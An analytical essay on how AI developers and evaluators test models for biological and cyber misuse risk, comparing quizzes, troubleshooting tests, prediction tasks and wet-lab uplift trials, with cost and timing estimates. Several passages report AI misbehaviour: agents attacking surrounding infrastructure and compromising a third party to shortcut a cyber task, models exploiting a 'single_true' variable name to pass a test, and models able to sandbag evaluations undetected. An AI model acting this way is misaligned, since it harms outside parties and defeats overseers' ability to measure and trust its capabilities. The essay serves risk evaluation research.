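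Uplift trials therefore matter less in cyber. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a set of security tests for Meta's Llama 3 and other models, included a study of how much a model helped people. Such studies are still useful when an attacker directs the model step by step, but a trial with novices would badly understate the risk if the model could do the whole job after a single instruction.

Cyber tests are also dangerous to run because they are so close to real attacks. In 2026, agents working on ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI later built a simulation to see whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. A model that takes this shortcut can harm others, and it can also get a high score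 without the skill the test was supposed to measure. OpenAI has since used a version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout each run.

Biology evaluators work with harmless viruses, so they cannot come as close to a real attack as cyber evaluators can, and they should not. They also still need trials with people to measure hands-on laboratory skill.

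## Do current test suites test the wrong barriers?

Before releasing a model, a developer usually runs a suite of tests meant to cover a whole area of danger. Critics say the suites for biology test what is easy to grade and leave out the bottlenecks that stop attackers, so only wet-lab trials can show whether AI raises the risk. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes this criticism in order to answer it.

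The critics have a good case. A quiz is the easiest test to add to a suite, but attackers can already find online most of the facts it covers. In the earlier worked example, perfect information raised the attacker's chance of success by only one ninth.

Adding more quizzes of the same kind helps little, because they tend to be wrong about the real danger for the same reasons. If the errors of any two tests have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging *n* tests is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

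*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With ten tests and an invented correlation of 0.8, the answer is about 1.2. Righetti noted in the essay for METR that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across subjects. That doesn't prove that the errors are correlated too, since a more capable model may really be better at everything. But it is a reason to doubt that each score in a long list is separate evidence.

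Companies also have an incentive to choose tests that won't make them look bad whatever the score. A developer can present a low quiz score as reassuring and dismiss a high one because answering questions is different from carrying out an attack. SecureBio adds that once scores trigger costly safeguards, a company could suppress a model's performance on a test while the model's underlying ability keeps growing.

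### Epoch AI's audit

In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined what eight AI companies had published about biological risk. Benchmarks, which they defined as sets of closed-ended questions that a program marks, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not released any information about whether they ran biological evaluations.

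These percentages are weaker evidence for the charge than they seem, because the definition of a benchmark depends on a test's form, not on which barrier it measures. The VCT, a set of troubleshooting tasks, counts as a benchmark just as WMDP does. Those two and parts of LAB-Bench were the three most common publicly described benchmarks in the audit. The definition also excludes some tests of information, such as an expert questioning a model at length to see whether it knows rare facts.

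The percentages are based on few tests. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. If the percentages refer to those suites, they represent four of Anthropic's ten tests and two of OpenAI's four. Replacing one OpenAI test with a test of another kind would then change OpenAI's share by 25 percentage points.

Outsiders often cannot tell what tests other than benchmarks measure. In one Anthropic trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The company would have treated a score five times the internet group's as a sign of significant additional risk. The internet group scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%. Ho and Berg could not tell whether such a score was possible, because Anthropic had not published the range of scores.

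Some secrecy is reasonable. SecureBio points out that the case for keeping a test private is stronger the more closely the test resembles a specific threat, so the tests that best answer the critics may be the hardest for outsiders to check. But publishing the range of a score would not help an attacker.

### A recount by barrier

Sorting tests by barrier gives a different picture from sorting them by form. The table puts each test under the barrier that a solver has to get past in order to score, whatever the form of the answer:

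- Questions about facts or laboratory know-how go under missing information.
- Accounts of failed or flawed procedures go under undiagnosed failures.
- Hands-on work goes under practical skill.
- Long tasks and plans go under planning.

Predicting how new biological material will behave has its own row in the table because someone copying a known method doesn't need to do it. The table leaves out unscripted questioning by experts and refusal tests, which measure safeguards.

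| Barrier | OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | None | 3: World-Class Bio, Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Molecular Biology Capabilities Test |
| Undiagnosed failures | 4: VCT, free-text ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench, private quiz with Gryphon Scientific | 2: VCT and its second version |
| Lack of practical skill | None | None |
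| Poor planning | None | 2: ReproBAIT, and a test of getting past DNA suppliers' checks |
| Outside the four: predicting new biology | 4 prediction tests | None |

If short written answers count as close-ended, nine of these 15 tests are benchmarks in Epoch AI's sense, including half of OpenAI's. But only three of those nine are tests of information.

Some placements are debatable. OpenAI's private quiz mixes troubleshooting with obscure know-how, so it could move up a row. SecureBio's Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology tests cover practical laboratory work and could move down a row. Between one and four of the 15 tests are about information, depending on these choices.

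OpenAI's addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6, from the end of October, has a similar balance, with the same four prediction tests and four others, one of them under the heading "Biorisk knowledge". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests for its two danger levels from a group of informational assessments.

Turner quotes the card's descriptions of two exploratory tests that are even less like a quiz on known facts. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates the chance that an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 results that seven academics have not yet made public. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent a method for a prediction task in computational biology, and graders score the method's accuracy and novelty separately. Bio-Probe is too small to measure accuracy precisely. A model that predicted 15 of the 21 results correctly could have a true success rate from about 50% to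 86%.

Anthropic's suite for Claude Mythos Preview, from earlier in 2026, has more tests of planning, at least four in all. An unofficial guide's page on *SecureBio* lists the VCT, long virology tasks for an agent and a DNA-screening test among the automated evaluations. Anthropic also ran the two trials in which biologists wrote plans with the model.

Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *2025 in Review* that a central aim of SecureBio's work in 2025 was to go beyond assessing whether a model knows biology and assess whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

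The row for practical skill remains empty. OpenAI's four tests for a novice's laboratory bottleneck are all written tests. The company also draws on earlier wet-lab studies, but it does not repeat them for each model.

### Which tests can still rule something out?

OpenAI's troubleshooting tests mostly no longer provide evidence that rules out dangerous capabilities, because GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four thresholds. The prediction tests still can provide such evidence, and they relate to the company's Critical level for biology, at which a model could either help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention.

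| What the model has to predict | Measure | GPT-6 Astra's best result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy virus shell package | Rank correlation | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well viruses enter cells from different mammals | Composite score | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus of bacteria and its host's DNA mutate over 30 days | Prediction error (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

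The model missed all four thresholds. It scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.30 on the human protein and matched it on the virus shell. OpenAI took three of the four datasets from unpublished laboratory work, so the models could not have memorised those answers. These results are more useful evidence about expert attackers than another high score on a virology quiz.

OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, and for the three newest tests it set them partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts. The tasks also differ from the dangerous work they are meant to represent, since predicting how a virus that infects bacteria evolves is not the same as designing a human pathogen.

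Software flaws can also undermine a test built on careful data. OpenAI is retiring an earlier test in which the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many do. Some interim versions of the model inferred that only one did from a variable name in the test software that contained "single_true".

Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse on the tests for OpenAI's lower danger level and slightly better overall on those for Critical. He worries that the model may recognise tests and deliberately underperform. If it does, the problem is most serious for the prediction tests, because a low score on them is still the basis for saying that a model is not too dangerous.

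### What hardly any test covers

The largest gap is in testing trained biologists at the bench. Anthropic's plan-writing trials used people with doctoral-level training, but nobody carried out the plans. The two laboratory trials used novices. Yet SecureBio expects that the first people to misuse AI this way are more likely to be those who could almost have managed without it than complete beginners. If SecureBio is right, the only large laboratory trial measured uplift for the wrong group.

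Trials with experts are harder to recruit for and to score, and they may involve dual-use research, which could be used for both good and harm. Righetti writes in the essay for METR that such studies need stricter oversight.

Equipment and materials are another gap. Virologists quoted by Ho and Berg say that making a virus synthetically takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. As far as Ho and Berg could tell, existing evaluations tested this marginally at best. Anthropic's acquisition trial may have covered part of the planning, but a plan to buy equipment does not show that someone could get it. The Active Site trial supplied the equipment and materials, so it did not test whether participants could obtain them.

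How much this matters depends on the attacker. Ho and Berg note that many people already have access to suitable laboratories, and that some routes may not need one. Equipment is hardly a barrier for a graduate student with a key to the building, but someone working at home may never get past it. Researchers could safely measure part of how much a model helps with this barrier by asking people to plan and price an ordinary teaching laboratory on a fixed budget, some with a model and some without. Laboratory managers could then identify what each plan had left out.

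Test suites cover teamwork even less. In RAND's 2024 study, teams wrote attack plans together, but the experts scored the plans, not how well the teams cooperated. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model can help people who each know one part of the work fit those parts together, as the designers at Stepnogorsk did.

OpenAI has begun to identify some of these gaps for the Critical level. After a workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, it named five bottlenecks: creative ideation, novel design, wet-lab assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. The prediction tests relate to novel design, and the simulated laboratory in the GPT-6.2 card relates to automation. None of the eight tests in the GPT-6 Astra suite measures operational assistance, which probably includes buying equipment and running a team.

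### Are quizzes cheap?

Righetti's essay for METR gives estimated costs of $0.4 million for the VCT, $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and $1.9 million for the Active Site trial, the largest laboratory trial so far. LAB-Bench, one of the three most common benchmarks, therefore cost about 50% more than that trial. The criticism that companies test the wrong barriers assumes that they choose quizzes because quizzes are cheap, and these estimates cast doubt on that assumption.

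By contrast, SecureBio says a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a well-powered trial costs millions. The VCT and WMDP, which cost just over $200,000, fit that range for benchmarks. LAB-Bench cost far more, perhaps because it covers so many kinds of research task. Righetti helped to run the trial and SecureBio builds benchmarks, so both have an interest in the comparison. Their accounts disagree less than they seem to, because benchmarks vary enormously in price and only the cheaper ones cost much less than a trial.

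The bigger difference is the cost of reusing a test. Running an existing benchmark on a new model costs a fraction of what building the benchmark cost, although SecureBio notes that the cost can still be significant if the model does a lot of computing for each answer. If a run costs $5,000, the cost per model depends mostly on how many models the test can usefully examine before it saturates.

| Benchmark | Cost to build | Cost per model if it serves 4 models | Cost per model if it serves 20 models |
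|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | $0.4 million | $105,000 | $25,000 |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | $730,000 | $150,000 |

Righetti similarly argues that if much of a benchmark's value lies in showing that models do not beat experts, and models beat them within months, its yearly cost gets closer to that of a trial. If the Active Site result informed decisions about four models, it cost $475,000 per model, which is less than the figure for LAB-Bench in the same column.

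Righetti writes that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that giving participants another model is straightforward, which is true while the trial is running. But all the models in the Active Site trial went to the same group of people, so the result does not separate the models' effects. To measure one model by itself, researchers would need another group of about the same size. They would also need new novices to test a model that comes out after the trial, because the original participants have had eight weeks of practice.

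### Weeks for a release, months for a trial

Time limits testing more than money does. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio got access. That is less than half the time that the Active Site participants spent in the laboratory.

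Preparing that trial took far longer. According to the essay for METR, four people worked on it full time for more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. Righetti considers a shortage of talent a bigger obstacle than cost, especially a shortage of people who can run a large study's operations. More money alone would not make a trial short enough to fit between the end of a model's training and its release.

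SecureBio's quick tests led OpenAI to change the model during those 22 days. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its separate biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of the requests in the DNA-screening test. Earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The finding concerned safeguards, not uplift, but it shows the practical value of a test that produces results within a week.

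Righetti proposes continuing to run benchmarks for every release and adding a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check what the benchmark results mean. SecureBio thinks researchers might manage one trial a year. Both schedules depend on a company being able to tighten its safeguards after a bad result. A company can't do that once it has published a model's weights, so for open-weight models the evidence has to come before release.

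### Is a quiz better than an argument?

SecureBio's main reply to the critics is a ranking of evidence, with theoretical arguments at the bottom. Evaluations of the model alone, from multiple-choice quizzes to long agentic tasks, come next. Trials with people in wet labs rank above them, and actual attacks or near misses are at the top. SecureBio compares evaluations to the test-tube studies that drug developers run before clinical trials. Both are less realistic than trials with people, but affordable and quick enough to repeat.

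Arguments about past weapons programmes helped persuade people to take the risk seriously, but they can't show whether this month's model is more dangerous than last month's. A set of good evaluations can detect small differences between models. SecureBio concludes that people who dismiss evaluations altogether are demanding better evidence than the field can keep producing, given its costs and the pace of releases.

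The ranking is convincing as a general guide, but a test's place in it depends on what the test measures. An exact score on a barrier that no longer stops anyone can be less useful than a good historical argument about a barrier that still stops attackers. For example, the Stepnogorsk plant needed five years even with full protocols, which is better evidence about industrial production than any quiz score. SecureBio itself accepts that the relationship between scores and potential harm is poorly understood, and it ranks evaluations that resemble a real threat above a college-level quiz.

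SecureBio warns that trials can mislead too, because readers may take a result to mean "no risk" when the design could not have detected the risk. The Active Site trial, for example, would probably have missed even a doubling of novices' success. SecureBio considers small trials hardly better than anecdotes, and that would include the ten-person trial at Los Alamos. A model's clear failure on a well-run written test may be better evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability than a wet-lab trial with twenty participants.

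### Safeguards without proof of danger

Another reply to the charge is that a test suite can be useful without proving danger. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out serious risks. It had designed this level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain biological or similar weapons and use them. Ho and Berg thought the company was largely justified, even though they saw no strong evidence from existing tests that models could give amateurs that kind of help.

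Those two judgments are compatible if a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, as SecureBio argues it is. Suppose that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as wrongly restricting a harmless one. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, restricting it is worthwhile when

100 × *p* > 1 − *p*

which is true for any *p* above about 1%. Quizzes that leave the chance at 50% are then reason enough to act.

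The same calculation shows that quizzes are weaker evidence that a model is safe. In the earlier example, failing a quiz lowered the chance that the model was dangerous only from 50% to 11%, which is still far above 1%. Two failures would lower it to 1.5% and three to 0.2%, but only if the tests' errors were independent, and the errors of three quizzes about the same barrier are not. A suite that covers several barriers is therefore most useful to a developer who wants to show that a model is safe.

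Precaution also has a downside, mostly for people with legitimate questions. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra stricter training on biology than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 0.998 for safety on a test of severe requests, up from Sol's 0.943. But its score for avoiding unnecessary refusals on harmless biology questions was 0.978, down from 0.989, so these refusals roughly doubled from a low level. If a wet-lab trial showed that the model adds little to what novices can do, OpenAI could relax some of these limits.

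High test scores can justify adding safeguards as a precaution only once at each level. After a company has added them, it needs evidence other than more high scores on the same tests to decide whether to strengthen or relax them.

### How much of the charge survives

The claim that test suites consist mainly of questions about information was more accurate in 2025 than it is now. At most four of the 15 tests in the recount are about information, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer tests involve planning, simulation and prediction. However, the counts give a 60-question quiz the same weight as a long agentic task, and they cover well-resourced evaluators. Ho and Berg's figure of 80% for Google DeepMind described the suite for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The original criticism can still be made of a smaller developer that reports little beyond WMDP.

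The claim that suites do not test what stops a novice is partly right. Troubleshooting is a real barrier, and it has more tests than any other barrier in the recount. But models already do so well on those tests that the results rarely change a decision, and the suites don't measure what happens when a person tries to follow a model's advice.

It would be unfair to blame companies for this limitation of their release suites, because they can't run an eight-week trial in three weeks. The more serious failure is that researchers have not built the slower series of trials that the suites depend on. There has been only one large trial, which tested novices using models from mid-2025. Running two a year at the same price would cost $3.8 million annually, about a third more than it cost to build LAB-Bench.

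## How can an evaluator choose and combine formats?

An evaluator who has a few weeks and a limited budget to assess a new model cannot run every kind of test. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends anticipating misuse before measuring it. The procedure below likewise starts from the attacker rather than from the available tests.

1. Name the attacker, including their training, money, time and aim.
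2. List the steps the attacker has to complete.
3. For each step, write down which barrier limits this attacker most and what the evidence for that is.
4. Pick the cheapest format with at least one possible result that would change the risk estimate enough to matter.
5. State beforehand what each result would mean.
6. Move to a costlier format when the cheap one can no longer rule anything out.

Google DeepMind researchers do the third step for cyberattacks by measuring what each stage costs the attacker. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk from SecureBio, describes a similar approach in biology, in which each test measures one specific capability and a suite combines the tests that matter for one route of attack.

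### A beginner and a dish of cells

An evaluator can try the procedure on a harmless task, such as keeping a standard line of cells alive. A beginner with an equipped lab, eight weeks and the internet stands in for the attacker. The goal can be the one Hong and colleagues set, which is to move the cells to fresh dishes three times, with at least 70% alive after the first move and at least 85% after each of the others. The beginner has to find out what the cells need, choose materials, move the cells, notice when something goes wrong and keep to a schedule.

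The Active Site trial provides evidence for the third step. With only the internet, 55.3% of beginners succeeded, so most could find the information they needed, and a perfect model could multiply the success rate by no more than 1.8. Success was also more clearly associated with reasoning scores than with biology experience, which is weak evidence that diagnosis or planning is the bottleneck. The evaluator should test those two barriers first but keep a way to check the other barriers.

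| Barrier | Test | Comparison group | What a poor result would change | What a good result would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Short written questions about what the cells need | Beginners with a search engine and an hour | The model may mislead beginners, so expect no uplift from its facts | Nothing, unless the beginners do much worse |
| Undiagnosed failures | A conversation about a failing dish, in which the model learns only what a beginner would mention unless it asks | Beginners with the internet and the same dish | Lower the estimate of uplift, and perhaps stop | Raise the estimate and prepare a bench trial |
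| Lack of practical skill | One move to a fresh dish, with the same correct instructions for everyone and the model for a random half | The half without the model | Any uplift probably comes from information, diagnosis or planning | Written tests understate the uplift |
| Poor planning | A simulated eight weeks with late deliveries and a contaminated dish | Beginners who run the same simulation with only the internet | Expect little help with long projects | Test whether beginners follow the model's plan in a lab |

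The failing dishes for the conversation test could come from earlier participants' notebooks. OpenAI's BioBasicsBench, which uses raw data from routine laboratory work, is a ready-made alternative, but it does not measure how well a beginner describes a problem.

The fourth step requires a decision that the test could change. Suppose the question is whether a new model helps beginners as much as the Active Site trial suggested, raising success from 55.3% to 68.8%. The evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. The evaluator considers missing such a model four times as bad as a false alarm, and so will add safeguards if the chance is above 20%. The percentages in the table are invented.

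| Test | Helpful models that do well | Other models that do well | Chance that the model helps, after a good result | The same chance after a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge quiz | 99% | 97% | 51% | 25% |
| Troubleshooting conversation | 90% | 40% | 69% | 14% |
| Uplift trial with 80% power | 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |

The evaluator can skip the quiz, because neither result would bring the chance that the model is helpful below 20%, and the evaluator would add safeguards either way. The troubleshooting conversation is the cheapest test that could change that decision. A poor result in the conversation is slightly more reassuring here than a trial that finds nothing, because the trial misses one in five helpful models.

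If the model does well in the conversation, the next step is a trial. A trial with 80% power that finds no effect would lower the chance that the model helps from 69% to 32%, which is still above the line. With 95% power, the chance would fall to 11%. Under the one-sided test that Active Site used, 80% power requires about 160 people in each group, and 95% power requires about 275. The evaluator should know before recruiting anyone that the smaller trial could confirm that the model helps but could not clear it.

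To state in advance what each result will mean, an evaluator also needs to run a pilot, because a pass mark may be set at the wrong level. Active Site had to add an easier pass mark to its pipetting test on the second day because so few participants were reaching the original one.

The evaluator should also decide what to conclude if both groups do well. In that case, many beginners can do the task. This may be alarming if the task resembles part of an attack, but restricting the model would do little to change it.

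### The same procedure for a trained biologist

Trained biologists can already keep the cells alive. If 95% of them succeed without a model, a model can raise the success rate by at most five percentage points, so the task cannot measure uplift for this group. The evaluator has to return to the second step and list harder tasks, such as deciding what to do after an ambiguous result.

SecureBio's April 2026 tests of GPT-5.5 give some evidence about where such a person might benefit. Three specialists talked with pre-release versions of the model for about 22 hours and found that it tended to give high-level direction and withhold practical detail. That probably makes it less helpful to novices, but it could still help experienced people find the obstacles in a research project. When given a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished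 study.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named LAB-Bench, is a cheap existing test of this ability. Its 20 tasks are built from real records in drug discovery and genomics. An agent receives the records that existed when a laboratory had to make a decision, and it must commit to the next step. Its answer is scored by the share of 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria it meets, which are based on what the laboratory actually decided. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40.5%, so the test is far from saturated.

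These scores are weaker evidence for ruling out danger than they appear. Reilly and colleagues found that the agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A trained biologist, unlike a novice, could often supply such a hint. The right comparison is therefore between biologists with and without the model, on the same decisions. If the model makes no difference to those decisions, evaluators can postpone an expensive bench trial with experts.

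The level of concern also depends on the attacker. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. It judged that its Mythos 5 model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, and called the second conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Evaluators may soon need the more expensive formats for that group.

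### Climbing the ladder too late

Righetti's 2024 essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a danger in starting with cheap tests. It imagines the head of an AI company who wants to know whether a new model is dangerous. The model passes a biology quiz, but sceptics reply that anyone could look up the answers. Experts write questions that a search engine can't answer, and the model passes those too. The sceptics then point out that laboratory work requires adapting a procedure to local conditions. Later the model passes a troubleshooting test, and they doubt that a beginner would know what to ask. Even if the model helps beginners in a laboratory, people can object to the choice of tasks or participants.

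At each step of this ladder, failing a test is reassuring, but passing it leads only to a harder test. Models might therefore pass every available test while decision-makers still consider the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. Righetti thought that models could match experts on all the existing tests as soon as 2025 or 2026. In April 2025, o3 did so on virology troubleshooting.

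Righetti proposed working backwards from a test that would convince people. In this trial, non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, three months and a secure laboratory like one in a garage, and would have to find the procedure and buy the equipment alone. People would need to agree beforehand on how many successes would justify action, and Righetti left open whether 5% would be enough.

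The Active Site trial was a partial version of this. With 153 participants, as in that trial, the $50,000 grants alone would cost about $7.7 million, four times the trial's total cost.

Under the ladder argument, evaluators can still run the cheapest tests first and the hardest last, while building them in the opposite order. A large trial takes so long to prepare that a team has to start on it while models are still failing the cheap tests.

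### Screening with cheap tests

*Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (Barrett et al., 2024) proposes running open benchmarks often during development and following up with red teaming when a model scores high. Open benchmarks are cheap but have to leave out sensitive details. Red teaming, in which experts privately probe a model for dangerous abilities, can include those details but costs much more. The paper also recommends first putting a range of models through both to check whether the scores agree.

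Benchmark screening saves money if it avoids enough expert assessments to cover its own cost. As an invented example, suppose a benchmark run costs $5,000 and an expert assessment costs $200,000. Assessing ten models without screening costs $2 million. If only two score high on the benchmark, screening all ten and assessing those two costs $450,000. If all ten score high, all ten still need an assessment, and screening raises the total to $2.05 million.

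For the leading models, biology is now close to that last case. SecureBio's public dashboard, which covers more than three years and nine companies, shows frontier models scoring above the human-expert baselines. With a threshold at expert level, almost every new flagship model would go on to the costly assessment.

Screening can still work if it tests whether a new model is more capable than the last one that was fully assessed. The harder tasks that Ellison and colleagues identified suit this purpose because models still score differently on them. Evaluators could apply the earlier assessment to a new model that scores no better on these tasks, and run a new full assessment on one that scores much better. They can use the original kind of screening for older and smaller models, which still fail some tests.

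Any such screen has a weakness, because models that score low receive no further testing. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. This does not show that the model does so unprompted, but a model that did would avoid the full assessment, which is the test most likely to expose it. Evaluators could reduce the problem by also giving the full assessment to a random sample of low-scoring models.

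### Correlates of uplift

Barrett and colleagues wanted to know whether scores from cheap tests agree with expert assessments. SecureBio proposes a more demanding check, which compares the scores with results from people working in a laboratory. It calls cheap tests that track those results "correlates of uplift", after the correlates of protection used in vaccine research. A correlate of protection is an easily measured feature of the immune system, such as the level of an antibody in the blood, that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine will protect people. Once it has proved reliable, they can use it to learn something about a new vaccine without waiting to see who falls ill.

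To find a correlate of uplift, researchers would go through a trial's records and note where the model helped participants get past a problem and where it failed to. They would then look for a benchmark task on the same problem, or could write one if none exists. If one model led participants into a common mistake and another did not, the benchmark should show the same difference. SecureBio estimates that a working correlate would cost at most about a tenth as much as a trial, and evaluators could run it on every model before release.

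Rodriguez and colleagues have in effect produced a candidate correlate, the accuracy of models' advice on the cloning task, which rose between mid-2025 and 2026. To validate it, a trial would have to show that novices succeed more often with the more accurate models.

Validation needs several kinds of data:

- uplift for several models of different ability, each measured in its own random group on the same tasks
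- test scores for exactly those versions of the models, with the same safeguards on or off
- records of what participants asked, what advice they received and what they then did
- at least one later trial whose result the researchers predict from the scores before it begins

The Active Site trial provides at most one data point, because it did not separate the effects of different models. With two data points, any score would seem to predict uplift perfectly, since a straight line always fits two points. With three, the correlation between score and uplift would have to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That threshold falls to 0.88 with five data points and 0.63 with ten.

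Each point is also imprecise. The gain in cell culture was 13.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points. If 65% of beginners would succeed with one model and 75% with a better one, researchers would need about 260 people using each model to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference.

Studying single steps would give researchers more data points. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and for each one researchers could compare the quality of the models' advice with how many more people completed the step with the models' help. The results for these steps are far from independent, but a step-level study could still identify bad candidate tests early, such as one on which models improve while their advice on the corresponding step does not.

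Even a validated correlate could stop working. A developer can train a model to do well or badly on a particular test, whereas an antibody level does not change because a regulator relies on it. A correlate found with novices may also fail for experts, who need different help. Evaluators would have to keep some tasks private and periodically repeat the comparison with a laboratory trial.

### Two trials a year

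Righetti proposes in the essay for METR that evaluators run about two laboratory trials a year alongside benchmarks on every release, which could supply this evidence. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, researchers could run a continuous trial and recruit new participants as new models came out.

The proposal applies only when a company can meaningfully reverse a release decision, for example by tightening the safeguards on a closed model. A higher risk may be tolerable for a few months if misuse is unlikely in that time. Righetti also excludes cases where the stakes between trials are too high or the next trial is too far away.

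If a company released a model just after a trial began, the next trial might not start for six months, and its laboratory work would take another eight weeks. The Active Site paper appeared six months after the last session. At that pace, the result would come 14 months after the model's release, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then. Cutting the analysis to one month would reduce the total to nine months.

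Reversibility also depends on having safeguards ready. Righetti suspects that the filters companies now use against dangerous biology requests took teams of engineers months to build. He argues that developers should build and test such safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. Developers can still change a closed model's safeguards after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, from August 2026, describes work on the filters of a model already in use to give legitimate researchers wider access.

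A trial that finds uplift stays relevant for longer than one that finds none. As a reader of SecureBio's proposal pointed out, if one model clearly helps novices, its more capable successor presumably does too, and evaluators then need to know whether the safeguards hold. A finding of no uplift may not apply to the next model released. Regular trials are therefore most valuable while they still find no uplift. Once a trial clearly finds uplift, the money may be better spent on testing safeguards or on trials with a different kind of attacker.

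### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight release does not meet Righetti's condition, so the evidence has to come before release, and it also has to be stronger. In the cell-culture example, a miss was four times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for action was 20%. Suppose a company could correct a mistake with a closed model after six months, but people would keep using an open one for five years. If the harm grows in proportion to time, a miss with the open model is ten times as bad as one with the closed model, and the threshold falls to about 2.4%.

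An evaluator can no longer clear a model with the troubleshooting conversation alone, since a poor result leaves the chance at 14%. If a trial with 80% power also finds nothing, the chance falls to 3.4%, which is still too high. With 95% power, it falls to 0.9%. Both of these lower figures assume that the two tests' errors are independent, so the real figures would probably be higher.

The trial also has to use the model an attacker could have, not just the one the developer publishes. Hong and colleagues caution that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with extra tools built around a model. For an open-weight model, evaluators would need to remove the refusals, train the model further on relevant biology and give it good tools before novices used it.

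A developer could keep the model on its own servers, with safeguards, until such a trial had finished. But a delay of several months is a serious disadvantage in a fast-moving market, and a small developer may not be able to pay for the trial. A developer whose model is less capable than the best closed models could instead rely on trials of those models. If a stronger model had shown no uplift with its safeguards off, a weaker one would probably show none on the same tasks. But the developer would need a validated correlate of uplift to show that its model is weaker in the ways that matter, even after others train it further.
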